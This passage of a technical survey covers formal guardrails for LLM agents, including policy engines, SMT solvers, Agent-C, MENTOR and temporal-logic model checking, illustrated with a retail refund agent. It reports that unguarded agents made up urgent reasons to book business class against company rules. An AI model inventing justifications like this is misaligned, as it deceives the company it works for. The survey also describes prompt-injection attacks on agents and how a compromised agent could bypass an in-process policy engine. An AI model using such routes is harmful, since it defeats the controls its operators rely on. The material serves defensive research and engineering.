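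Progent fits the retail agent less well, because Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. A shop can't assume this, as its policy exists partly to stop customers from getting refunds they aren't owed. The shop could write fixed rules, which Progent evaluates before the task-specific ones. But Progent's conditions can refer only to constants and the call's arguments, so a rule can require a particular payment ID but can't look up which card paid for the order. The language model would have to copy the right ID from the order record into the policy, and if it copied the Mastercard's ID, the engine would allow the wrong refund.

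*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether handwritten policies are correct and complete. It also warns that malicious tool results could cause the update mechanism to loosen a policy. The solver's check now detects such a change, but a hurried approver may still accept it.

### Rules about where data came from

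Whether an email is safe can depend on what the agent read before writing it. FORGE therefore records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Two rules are enough to trace the influence of untrusted text:

```
Influenced(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Influenced(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Influenced(d).
```

The second rule refers to itself, so the label passes along a chain of events of any length. Another pair of rules can track secrets in the same way. A prohibition can then deny any email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and a secret, even if the material passed through several agents.

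FORGE draws these edges cautiously, treating each model reply as dependent on every message in the history the model received. Once an agent has read an untrusted document, everything it does while that document is in its history counts as influenced. Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using an agent whose prompt already repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without FORGE, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. A strict policy from FIDES, an earlier system, blocks any consequential call once untrusted text is in the agent's context. It reduced successful attacks to 0.6% and completed tasks to 33.2%. Their own policy, which checks individual arguments and whether the user asked for the action, allowed 0.9% of attacks to succeed and reduced completed tasks to 62.5%, still a large loss.

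Results were better on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, where the rules track each order's original payment method as the agent looks up and changes orders. The refund to the Mastercard requires this kind of tracking. Across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the average success rate rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gain is small partly because FORGE blocked any actions in only 72 of the 342 combinations of task and model. In those 72, the success rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

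CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, limits the effects of planted text by fixing the agent's steps before the agent reads any of it. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL extracts the control flow (which steps run, and in what order) and the data flow (which results feed which steps) from the trusted user request. For a return, the steps might be to look up the order, read its payment method and refund the item to that method. Tool results can then supply values but not add steps, so a product description that tells the agent to also exchange the customer's headphones has no effect. Planted text can still supply a bad value. If a step takes a gift card number from a message, whoever wrote the message chooses the card, unless a further rule forbids it. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and makes the agent less useful.

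### Policy engines from cloud computing

Companies used rule engines long before they used agents. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine with its own language, Rego, is the de facto standard for cloud infrastructure, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). Developers write their policies as version-controlled code, and the infrastructure queries OPA before it carries out an operation. Similarly, a shop's guardrail could send OPA the proposed refund and the order record, and a Rego rule would compare the payment methods in the two. However, OPA was not built for agents, so the developer has to decide when to query it and which facts to send.

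Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, consists of seven packages available for five programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. One package, Agent OS, is a policy engine that intercepts each action before execution and evaluates rules written in Rego, in Amazon's policy language Cedar, or in YAML, a plain text format for settings. Other packages give agents cryptographic identities, score how far to trust them on a scale from 0 to 1,000, or shut them down in an emergency.

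The toolkit attaches to extension points that agent frameworks already have, such as callback handlers in LangChain and the plugin system of Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't need to rewrite their agents. It also has adapters for the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Haystack and PydanticAI. The toolkit isn't entirely deterministic, since Help Net Security notes that its policy engine includes a classifier of the agent's intent, meant to catch hijacked goals. A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, makes it easier to use policy languages like Rego. Microsoft describes it as a portable file that defines where, when and how to evaluate policies, for any framework or engine.

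The toolkit is still changing. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, describes version 3.7.0 as production-quality but still in public preview. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake after version 4, advises companies not to commit to the toolkit until its division into packages is stable and Microsoft has handed the project to a foundation, as it said it would. Rubinlake also expects most teams to have more trouble deciding who owns the policy files than running the engine.

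The policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026), which presents a competing design, argues that a compromised agent could therefore change the policy, skip the check or call tools directly. These attacks require the agent to run code in that process, which a retail agent with a fixed set of tools can't do, though a coding agent might. According to the third-party guide, the toolkit's own documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

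### Keeping track of the order of steps

Microsoft describes the toolkit's policy engine as stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between calls. A stateless engine can't enforce the rule that customers must authenticate before the agent reads an order, unless something else remembers whether they have. Developers can write that part themselves. In Python, it might look like this, with a separate copy running for each conversation:

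```python
customer = None                      # nobody has authenticated yet

def after_call(call, result):
    global customer
    if call.name == "find_customer" and result.ok:
        customer = result.customer_id

def before_call(call):
    if call.name == "read_order":
        return owner_of(call.args["order_id"]) == customer
    return True
```

The first function runs after each tool call and records which customer has authenticated. The second runs before each call and lets the agent read an order only if it belongs to that customer. An engine such as OPA could make this comparison if the code passed it the customer's identity. AgentSpec needs less extra code, because its predicates receive the trace and can search it for a successful lookup. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) tests a variant of AgentSpec that searches earlier records from the whole session, including those of other agents.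 However, this variant has no structured record of which source each value came from.

The Python code above has a subtle mistake. If nobody has authenticated, `customer` is `None`, Python's value for "nothing". If the database also fails to answer, `owner_of` returns `None` too. The two values are equal, so the guardrail allows the call, and if the database has recovered a moment later, a stranger can read the order. The fix is to check first that `customer` has a value, but nothing in the code indicates that this check is needed.

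Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, accept that custom code can enforce rules about a finite history, but object that developers have to rewrite it for each application, which makes it hard to audit, reuse or verify. Checking for confirmation takes more code than checking for authentication, because the guardrail has to store what the customer agreed to and delete the record once the agent has used it. If the agent can make several calls at once, the code also has to prevent two refunds from using the same confirmation.

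Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

### Conflicting rules and forgotten cases

An engine can evaluate every rule correctly without revealing that two of them conflict. Suppose the shop's fraud team adds a rule that prohibits refunds of more than $500 to gift cards. The customer with the two tablets paid $989.70 by gift card. The refund rule allows a refund only to a gift card, and the new rule prohibits a gift card refund this large, so the engine will correctly deny whatever the agent proposes and the customer can't get the money back. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the shop will probably learn of the conflict only when a customer complains.

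Forgotten cases are harder to notice, and their outcome depends on whether the guardrail allows or blocks calls that no rule covers. When a customer exchanges an item for a cheaper one, the shop must refund the difference, but a developer may have written the refund rule only for the function that handles returns. AgentSpec or Invariant would then allow an exchange that sends the difference to the wrong card, because no rule mentions exchanges. Progent would block every exchange until somebody wrote a rule for exchanges. Customers would soon report the blocked exchanges, but the wrong payments could continue for months.

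Some of the rules that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues blocked safe actions, and others missed unsafe ones. A rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring of liquids prohibited all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A rule meant to keep things that shouldn't be heated off the stove missed a kettle full of wine. The rules for a coding agent protected the system files named in the examples but not similar ones.

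Adding more rules doesn't always help. Security staff may read a stored password to fix a fault, and an attacker may run the same command to steal it, so a rule that checks only the command treats both cases the same way. *AgentTrust* reports that handwritten rules for actions in cloud systems raised accuracy on unseen cases from 48% to 56%, but didn't improve it in any category where the danger depends on meaning rather than on fixed wording. The refund rule avoids this problem because it compares the call with the order record.

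Developers can find some of these mistakes before deployment, but only with a separate tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* mentions a tool for Progent that looks for overlapping conditions. Palumbo and colleagues note that developers can check a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules, and ask under what conditions it would block a given action. They caution that these checks may be incomplete if the rules are recursive, and that nothing at run time can supply a condition the policy writer left out.

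## Guardrails that use SMT solvers

An SMT solver can search through calls that nobody has made yet, so developers can use one to find conflicts and missing cases in a policy before customers encounter them. Some guardrails run a solver during the agent's task, while other tools use one to check the policy before deployment.

### From a refund to a formula

Suppose a customer paid for an order with credit card $c_1$ and has one gift card, $g_1$, on their account. The agent proposes a refund to $p_9$, a PayPal account. A guardrail can write the call, the shop's records and the refund rule as a single formula:

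$$\underbrace{m = p_9}_{\text{call}} \;\land\; \underbrace{\text{orig} = c_1 \land \text{gift} = g_1}_{\text{records}} \;\land\; \underbrace{(m = \text{orig} \lor m = \text{gift})}_{\text{rule}}$$

The solver looks for values of $m$, $\text{orig}$ and $\text{gift}$ that make the formula true. The call and the records fix all three, which leaves $p_9 = c_1 \lor p_9 = g_1$. Both comparisons are false because $p_9$, $c_1$ and $g_1$ are different payment methods. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the guardrail denies the call. If the agent proposes $g_1$ instead, the second comparison is true, the solver returns "satisfiable", and the refund can go ahead.

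A solver can also return "unknown" when it runs out of time or when the formula is of a kind that no program can always decide.

The same answer from the solver can lead to different decisions, depending on the question. During a task, the guardrail usually checks whether the rules can hold, while a developer working before deployment usually checks whether something bad can happen.

| Solver's answer | During the task: can the rules hold if the agent makes this call? | Before deployment: can the policy allow a bad call? |
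|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Allow the call | Yes, and the solver returns an example |
| Unsatisfiable | Deny the call | No, for any values the formula covers |
| Unknown | Deny the call, if the guardrail fails closed | Nothing proved either way |

If a fact is missing from the formula, the guardrail may approve a call it should deny. For example, if the order database doesn't respond and the guardrail omits $\text{orig} = c_1$, the solver can assign any value to $\text{orig}$. Assigning $p_9$ makes the refund match the "original" payment method, so the formula is satisfiable and the guardrail approves the refund to PayPal. The Datalog rules in the previous section would deny it. A developer can avoid this problem by making the guardrail deny every call that lacks a record. The guardrail can also use the solver to look for values that break the rule, and allow the call only if none exist.

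When the guardrail has all the facts, though, it doesn't need a solver to check this refund, because two comparisons give the same verdict. A solver is useful at run time only if something is still unknown, such as what the agent will do later or which payment method it should have proposed.

### Agent-C

Developers usually put the policy in the agent's prompt. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) object that this doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it, and they propose checking tool use with an SMT solver. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, a system that also checks tool use with an SMT solver. Agent-C checks each proposed call together with everything the agent has done so far.

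Agent-C has its own language for rules, built on five predicates. *Before* requires an earlier call, *After* requires a later one, and *Seq* requires two calls in a given order. *Forall* constrains every call to a tool, and *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a condition. Rules can also refer to the output of an earlier call and to facts in the shop's database, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply. With simplified tool names, the authentication rule looks like this:

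```
Before(read_order(o), True,
       find_customer(e), output != "not found" && owner(o) == output)
```

The `True` means that the rule applies to every order. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists":

$$\forall t.\; \text{tool}_t = \text{read\_order} \Rightarrow \exists t' < t.\; \text{tool}_{t'} = \text{find\_customer} \land \text{out}_{t'} \neq \text{"not found"} \land \text{out}_{t'} = \text{owner}_t$$

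If the agent reads an order at step $t$, it must have looked up a customer at some earlier step $t'$. That lookup must have succeeded and returned the order's owner. Requiring the lookup to succeed rules out the kind of mistake in the previous section's Python guardrail, which treated two failed lookups as a match.

Agent-C then adds the trace to the formula, with every recorded call, output and database fact as a fixed value, and puts the proposed call at the end. If $\tau$ is this extended trace and $\Psi$ is the set of rules, Agent-C asks Z3 whether

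$$[\![\tau]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!]$$

is satisfiable, where the brackets stand for the translation into logic. The steps after the proposed call are still open, so the solver may fill them in however it likes. In effect, the question is whether any future would make the whole trace obey the rules.

If the agent's first call reads an order, no later call can satisfy the authentication rule, which requires a customer lookup before that read, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In an example from the paper, a customer wants to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, first tried to read the order. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then authenticated the customer by name and zip code and completed the exchange.

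Rules about later calls work differently. Suppose the shop requires the agent to send a receipt after every refund. When the agent proposes a refund, Agent-C allows it because the solver can satisfy the formula with a receipt at a later step. This happens even if the email system is down and no receipt can be sent. If the agent then tries to finish without sending the receipt, Agent-C adds a marker that rules out further calls. This makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the run ends with an error, but the customer already has the money.

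Combining rules can have side effects. A developer might want the agent to authenticate the customer, get confirmation, and then issue the refund. To enforce that order, the developer might write two *Before* rules, one requiring confirmation before a refund and one requiring authentication before confirmation. But the second rule applies to every confirmation, including those unrelated to refunds.

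Only the end of the trace changes from one call to the next, so Agent-C uses Z3's incremental mode, which lets the solver reuse results from earlier queries. Z3 has two minutes to answer each query. Agent-C discards the call on any answer other than "satisfiable", so it fails closed on "unknown".

### Replacing a rejected call

After rejecting a call, Agent-C tries to get another from the model. Its method depends on whether it can access the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).

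With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls how the model writes the call. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and Agent-C checks each argument's type, for example that an amount is a number. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the database facts it needs and queries the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C goes back to just before the tool's name and has the model write again from there, with a penalty on the choice that failed. The model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation. The paper also claims that Agent-C can check part of a call against the policy, but the published algorithm only sends complete calls to the solver.

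Commercial providers don't reveal probabilities for the full vocabulary, so with a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C has to wait for the whole tool call. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C sends the entire prompt again. The number of attempts is limited for both open and closed models. When they run out, Agent-C records an error with possible reasons, which the model can read at its next step. The experiments ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature zero, where a model mostly repeats its answer to the same prompt, so the error message probably helped Claude more than the retries did.

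On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 359 tokens per step when Agent-C could go back within a call, and 600 when it had to start over. Agent-C discarded 18 of the 359 and 257 of the 600. The agent obeyed the formalised policy in every run under both setups, so access to the probabilities reduces the number of tokens Agent-C uses but doesn't affect what it guarantees.

### What Agent-C's guarantee assumes

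The Agent-C paper proves that if a trace obeys the rules and Agent-C allows another call, the trace still obeys them with that call added. It also proves that every run that ends without an error obeys the rules. Both are pen-and-paper proofs about the algorithm, and they rely on assumptions about the database and the predicates.

The database must be consistent, and no other process may change it while the agent works. A real shop can't guarantee this. If a customer opens two chats about the same delivered order, two agents can each check that nobody has returned it and then both issue a refund, even though each agent's trace obeys the rules.

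The predicates must also match the policy's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a customer named Mia Garcia paid by credit card and demanded a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund when it had no guardrail, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a person. The rule behind the refusal requires that the refund's payment method either match the one on the order or have an ID containing the text "gift_card".

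The paper calls this a faithful translation of the policy, but the text match doesn't check whose gift card it is, so only the tool itself could stop a refund to someone else's card. The other alternative is also inexact. According to its description, the comparison function reads the *last* payment method on the order, which is the original method only if the customer has never changed it.

The confirmation check is weaker still. The researchers added a tool that only records the customer's approval in the trace, and the agent itself calls it. The solver therefore checks whether the agent recorded an approval, not whether the customer gave one. Because *Before* requires only that an earlier call exists, a single recorded approval can cover any number of later calls. In Sankar and colleagues' design, by contrast, each confirmation works only once.

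### MENTOR

A guardrail that blocks a call without suggesting another can leave the agent stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to book business class on a short flight. Company rules forbid this without an urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but couldn't suggest an alternative, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. Agents without a guardrail often made up an urgent reason.

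MENTOR, published in October 2026, blocks such calls and also tells the agent what to do next. The paper's main example is a trip from Toronto to Chicago under three rules:

1. Check the distance before booking anything.
2. Do not fly if the distance is under 500 km.
3. Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

The rules about order are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no booking until a distance check". Before deployment, MENTOR turns them into a graph of a game in which the agent chooses a tool call and its environment determines the result. At each position, MENTOR marks the tools that would make a violation unavoidable and those that would bring the agent closer to finishing. At the start, both kinds of booking are unsafe and the distance check counts as progress. Ending the task is unsafe until the agent has made a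 booking.

SMT constraints cover the arguments. For a flight on this route, the constraint is

$$\text{origin} = \text{Toronto} \land \text{destination} = \text{Chicago} \land (\text{class} \neq \text{business} \lor B)$$

where $B$ is true only if the history shows both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. The user gave no urgent reason, so $B$ is false.

MENTOR rejects the business-class booking by evaluating the proposed arguments directly, without the solver. It then leaves the class open and uses Z3 to find a value that the constraint permits. The agent receives the rule it broke and a corrected call that books economy. For the refund to $p_9$, the same kind of search would leave the payment method open and return $c_1$ or $g_1$.

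MENTOR can pass this advice to the agent in two ways. Its *prompt shield* adds the advice to the tool's output as text. Its *token shield*, which needs access to the model's probabilities, sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises the probability of useful ones. A small model may not follow written advice. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to check the inventory and then give a suitable food to a patient with low magnesium. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to give the patient milk and returned advice to check the inventory first. The model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. Under the token shield, it couldn't write the blocked call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

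Anand and colleagues mainly report how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. The table gives this figure without MENTOR and then with it. The MENTOR results use the token shield for Llama 3.1 and the prompt shield for the two commercial models.

| Tasks | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 6% → 38% | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
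| Treating patients | 21% → 42% | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 5% → 30% | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 20% → 57% | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Each row covers 43 to 57 tasks, and most standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points, so the change for Claude Haiku 4.5 in retail could be due to chance. The same four researchers also built MANTRA, the benchmark used for these figures. On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, the prompt shield raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

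MENTOR did not do best in every comparison. In retail, Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 18% with the token shield and 21% without it. On single attempts, Qwen3.6 scored higher with AgentSpec than with either form of MENTOR in company operations (84% against 79% and 74%) and slightly higher in retail. Anand and colleagues had written AgentSpec's rules using MENTOR's translation process. They left out Agent-C because, they write, its code was not available, although the Agent-C paper links to a repository.

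Another finding shows why a guardrail has to check the arguments of calls as well as their order. On a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, agents had to look up a patient's details, such as whether their insurance was valid, and then register the patient with the results. The benchmark's scorer didn't check the arguments. When Qwen3 ran unguarded, 68% of the runs scored as successful included a registration with details that didn't match the lookups. With the prompt shield, none of the successful runs did.

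MENTOR's verdicts are deterministic once it has its facts, but some of those facts come from a language model. This *labeler* turns the user's request and any free-text tool results into structured records, such as "urgent: false". On the patient tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the agent Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks in all three attempts. With any of five open-weight labelers used without further training, it completed between 2% and 7%. With a small open-weight labeler trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it completed 68%. Without a guardrail, Qwen3 completed 33% of the tasks in all *five* attempts, which is a harder test, so MENTOR with a poor labeler was much worse than no guardrail. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

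MENTOR also depends on a language model to translate the company's manual into rules, and Anand and colleagues don't claim that the translation is always correct. MENTOR doesn't fully enforce the rule that an agent must finish its duties. In the MANTRA tests, it let the agent stop after 25 calls even if the task was incomplete. Anand and colleagues consider MENTOR unsuitable for settings where the agent talks with people, because it checks only tool calls. The retail tasks in their tests are adapted from τ²-Bench, so the results don't show how MENTOR would perform when a shop's agent must obtain a customer's consent in conversation.

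### Examining a policy before deployment

A solver can also examine a policy without an agent, a trace or a database. The developer leaves the details of the call unspecified and asks the solver whether any values for them lead to a bad outcome.

Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, suits this use. A request goes through only if at least one Cedar rule permits it and none forbids it. The language has no loops, which makes it practical to translate a whole policy into a formula for an SMT solver. AWS uses Cedar in the Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents.

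Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $200 without a person's approval. Leaving out the payment method, the rule in Cedar could be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.cents <= 20000 };
```

Here `principal` is the customer, `resource` is the order, and the amount is in cents. After complaints about broken deliveries, a developer adds a rule for damaged goods:

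```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && resource.damaged };
```

The shop wants to know whether the policy now allows any refund above $200. For a customer $c$, the query is

$$\text{owner} = c \;\land\; (\text{cents} \le 20000 \lor \text{damaged}) \;\land\; \text{cents} > 20000$$

Before the change, the formula had no "or damaged", and no amount can be both at most 20,000 cents and above it, so the solver would have returned "unsatisfiable". Now it returns "satisfiable", with an example such as:

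- owner: $c$
- damaged: true
- amount: 20,001 cents, or $200.01

The new rule doesn't include the limit. If the shop wants the limit to apply to every refund, the developer can add a rule that forbids refunds above 20,000 cents, and the same query becomes unsatisfiable. If the shop meant to refund damaged goods in full, the policy is fine, and the developer should query undamaged goods instead.

The same method finds the conflict from the previous section, where the refund rule and a fraud rule together kept the customer with the two tablets from getting their money back. The developer asks the solver for an order on which the policy denies refunds both to the original payment method and to a gift card on the account. The solver could return an order for $500.01 paid by gift card.

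Developers can also compare two versions of a policy, much as Progent does when a model proposes new permissions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for CEL, a language used to write rules in systems such as Kubernetes. In one example, an agent simplifies a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. It removes a repeated condition but leaves out the brackets. Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the production condition now applies only to port 80. The verifier reports that the two versions differ and gives a case where the new one allows port 443 outside production. Once the brackets are restored, it confirms that the versions are equivalent. A reviewer could easily overlook missing brackets, and there will be more such changes to review as agents rewrite more configuration code.

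### CSL-Core and raucle-detect

Two small open-source projects offer this kind of analysis specifically for agents. Everything below comes from their developers' descriptions, not from independent evaluations.

CSL-Core is a Python package that lets developers write rules in its own language, check them with Z3, and enforce them at run time outside the model. According to the package page, limits written in a prompt, such as a maximum transfer of $1,000 for junior users, are unreliable because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore them. The page also claims that the model "simply cannot violate" the compiled rules, but that holds only if every call passes through CSL-Core and the rules cover the case. In another, more ambitious version of the description, the software scans a computer for AI agents, writes a policy for each one, and checks the policies with both Z3 and TLA+, a language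 for describing a system as a model that a program can search. It also tests the code that connects agents to their policies against known ways of bypassing it. A policy that software writes from standard limits may be consistent, but Z3 can't check whether those limits suit the business using it.

Raucle-detect checks a tool's declared interface against a policy. In an example from *Proofs, Not Statistics*, Raucle's announcement of version 0.9.0, a payment tool accepts amounts up to 1,000,000, but the policy sets a limit of 100. The check returns "refuted", with a transfer of 1,000,000 to an ordinary address as the counterexample. It can also return "proven" or, if the solver runs out of time, "undecided".

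In this example, lowering the tool's maximum to 100 would not be enough to prove the policy, because the policy also forbids payments to one particular address and the tool accepts any text as the recipient. The developer would also have to restrict the recipients.

Raucle-detect has similar checks for web addresses and database queries. The query check works only if the agent chooses from a fixed list of templates. The software won't run on interfaces it can't handle, such as those that refer to themselves or offer alternative forms. According to Raucle, a proof covers the declared interface and doesn't show that the agent is safe in general.

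The shop could use raucle-detect to check that its refund tool never accepts an amount over $200. It couldn't check the refund rule the same way, because the refund tool's interface defines a payment ID as text but doesn't include which card paid for which order.

### What a proved policy still depends on

An analysis before deployment covers every request that the formula can describe, including requests that no tester would think of. It needs no database, because the solver considers all possible values. At run time, however, the guardrail has to supply the correct values. A proof that no refund exceeds $200 applies only to the number in `context.cents`. If the code that fills in this number reads the price of one item when the agent is refunding three, the shop can pay out $600 despite the proof.

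The solver also has no information about the shop beyond what the developer has written down. It may return a counterexample that can't occur, such as a $200.01 refund on a $50 order. The developer can exclude such cases by adding assumptions, for instance that a refund never exceeds the price of the order. But if an assumption is false, the proof won't cover some cases that do occur.

A proof about a policy cannot reveal faults in the program that enforces it. Raucle attaches its proofs to signed permissions that expire. A post by Epic28 about Raucle's engineering describes a fault in the component that checks these permissions at run time. In a long session, the component kept accepting a permission after it expired because it had accepted that permission earlier. The developers changed the component to check the expiry date on every call and to deny the call if anything is missing.

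Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the proved limit doesn't cap the total refunded across requests. If the agent refunds $150 on a damaged order and then another $150 on the same order, the policy permits both, for a total of $300.

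## Model checking and temporal monitors

To stop an agent from issuing two $150 refunds on the same order, a guardrail needs a rule that covers both calls. Temporal logic is a notation for writing such rules. A model checker can check a planned workflow against them before deployment, and a runtime monitor can check the agent's calls as they happen.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic treats a trace as a sequence of steps, with a set of facts that are true or false at each one. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four main operators. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the version for traces that end:

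| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next") | There is a next step, and *p* is true there |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually") | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always") | *p* is true now and at every later step |
| $p\;\mathbf{U}\;q$ ("until") | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that |

The rule "no refund without an earlier confirmation" then looks like this:

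$$(\neg\text{refund}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{confirm}) \;\lor\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{refund}$$

The left half requires a confirmation at some point and no refund before it. The right half allows conversations without any refund. If the rule had only the left half, a conversation in which a customer just asks where a parcel is would break it, because "until" requires that the confirmation eventually happens.

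The trace "look up, confirm, refund" satisfies the formula, but "look up, refund, confirm" violates it. The trace "look up, confirm, refund, refund" also satisfies it, because the formula doesn't restrict what happens after the first confirmation. If the shop wants a new confirmation for every refund, the developer has to add a clause that reapplies the rule from the step after each refund.

### Finding the path that skips confirmation

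Suppose the developer builds the refund process as a fixed workflow with four nodes: look up the order, get confirmation, issue the refund, and end. An edge leads from each node to the next. Later, the developer adds an edge straight from the lookup to the refund as a shortcut for damaged goods.

A model checker first turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads one step at a time and stores only what is needed to check the rule. Here it has three states and starts in "waiting". A confirmation moves it to "confirmed", and a refund while it is still waiting moves it to "violated". Once it enters either of those states, it stays there.

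The checker then searches through pairs, each made up of a workflow node and an automaton state:

1. It starts at the lookup, with the automaton waiting.
2. It follows the edge to "get confirmation", which moves the automaton to "confirmed".
3. It follows the shortcut to "issue the refund", which moves the automaton to "violated".
4. It stops and reports the path: look up the order, issue the refund.

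If the developer removes the shortcut, the search can reach only four pairs. The automaton is in the waiting state at the lookup and in the confirmed state at the other three nodes, so no path through the workflow breaks the rule. An ordinary test would have revealed the shortcut only if it included returning a damaged item.

Four nodes are easy to search, but real systems have to track more. Recording whether the order is damaged splits each state into two. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number again, so *n* facts give $2^n$ combinations. With ten facts, the four-node workflow has up to 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 states. If the shop tracks whether each of ten orders has arrived, whether its customer has confirmed a refund and whether the refund has gone out, that makes 30 facts and up to about 4.3 billion states.

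This growth is called state explosion. A checker doesn't have to visit the many combinations that can never occur, but developers still have to leave facts out to keep the search manageable. The checker then can't find mistakes involving those facts. For example, the four-node workflow doesn't record payment methods, so searching it won't find a refund to the wrong card.

### AgentProof

Building the model by hand takes work. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an email workflow with eight nodes needed about 60 lines in the input language of SPIN, a long-established model checker. The paper's tool, AgentProof, instead extracts the graph from the program that defines the agent.

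AgentProof supports four agent frameworks, which describe workflows in different ways. LangGraph programs list nodes and edges explicitly. CrewAI programs list tasks, and AgentProof infers the edges from whether the tasks run in sequence or a manager assigns them. For AutoGen, it infers the edges from the order in which agents may speak. Google ADK nests agents inside one another, so AgentProof flattens them into a single graph.

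AgentProof then runs six checks on the shape of the graph. In one example, a developer adds a node that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the node that sends replies. Those drafts are never sent, though replies to urgent emails still go out. AgentProof reports the drafting node as a dead end and prints the path that leads to it.

For rules about order, it compiles each policy to an automaton and searches pairs as in the refund example. Its policy language has only seven forms and no operators for the past. It can't directly express the confirmation rule because its "until" accepts only plain events, not their absence. These limits can lead to errors, as in a published policy that is meant to require approval for software deployments. It reads `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which requires approval *after* the deployment. By the paper's definition, this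 form is violated only when a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approves would pass.

An optional check on the graph's shape can handle the refund workflow instead. AgentProof removes every node where a person has to act, then looks for a path to the refund tool, which it finds if the shortcut is present. In LangGraph programs, however, it recognises such nodes by the word "human" in their names. If the developer has named the node "get_confirmation", AgentProof will still report a missing human step even after they remove the shortcut.

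Xavier and colleagues tested AgentProof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. The graphs had 5 to 12 nodes, 8.2 on average. Five workflows had structural defects: two had dead ends, one could never reach its exit, one had a branching node whose edges lacked conditions, and one had a tool node without a tool. Ten had no step for a person, which may be fine for some low-risk tasks. The search for temporal violations never needed more than 24 pairs. It found one missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not exposed.

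These results show that the tool finds the kinds of mistakes its developers had in mind, but not how common those mistakes are in practice. The graphs are also far too small for state explosion to matter. The shape checks took about a tenth of a second on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, but adding nodes requires much less extra computation than adding facts. AgentProof's graphs leave out the facts that determine which branch a program takes, so the tool treats every branch as possible and may report a path that the program would never follow. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

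### Plans that the model invents as it goes

The retail agent in τ-bench has no fixed workflow. A graph of it would have one node for the model and one for each of its 15 tools, with edges from the model to every tool and back. One path leads straight from the model to the refund. A model checker will report that path whether the agent always asks for confirmation or never does. The report is correct, since nothing in the graph requires the model to ask, but the developer can't use it to find out whether this particular agent does.

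Some frameworks also let a program add agents or change the edges during a run. A check of the original graph doesn't cover the new one, so the developer would have to repeat the check after every change.

A developer can hard-code only the steps that matter. For example, the model could choose freely among the tools that read data but reach the refund tool only through a confirmation node. The checker could then prove that every plan the model might produce obeys the confirmation rule. But each such rule restricts the agent, and a developer who wants it to choose its own steps has to check the trace as the agent runs. Agent-C and MENTOR do this with a solver, while the monitors below use only temporal logic.

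### MonPoly on recorded attacks

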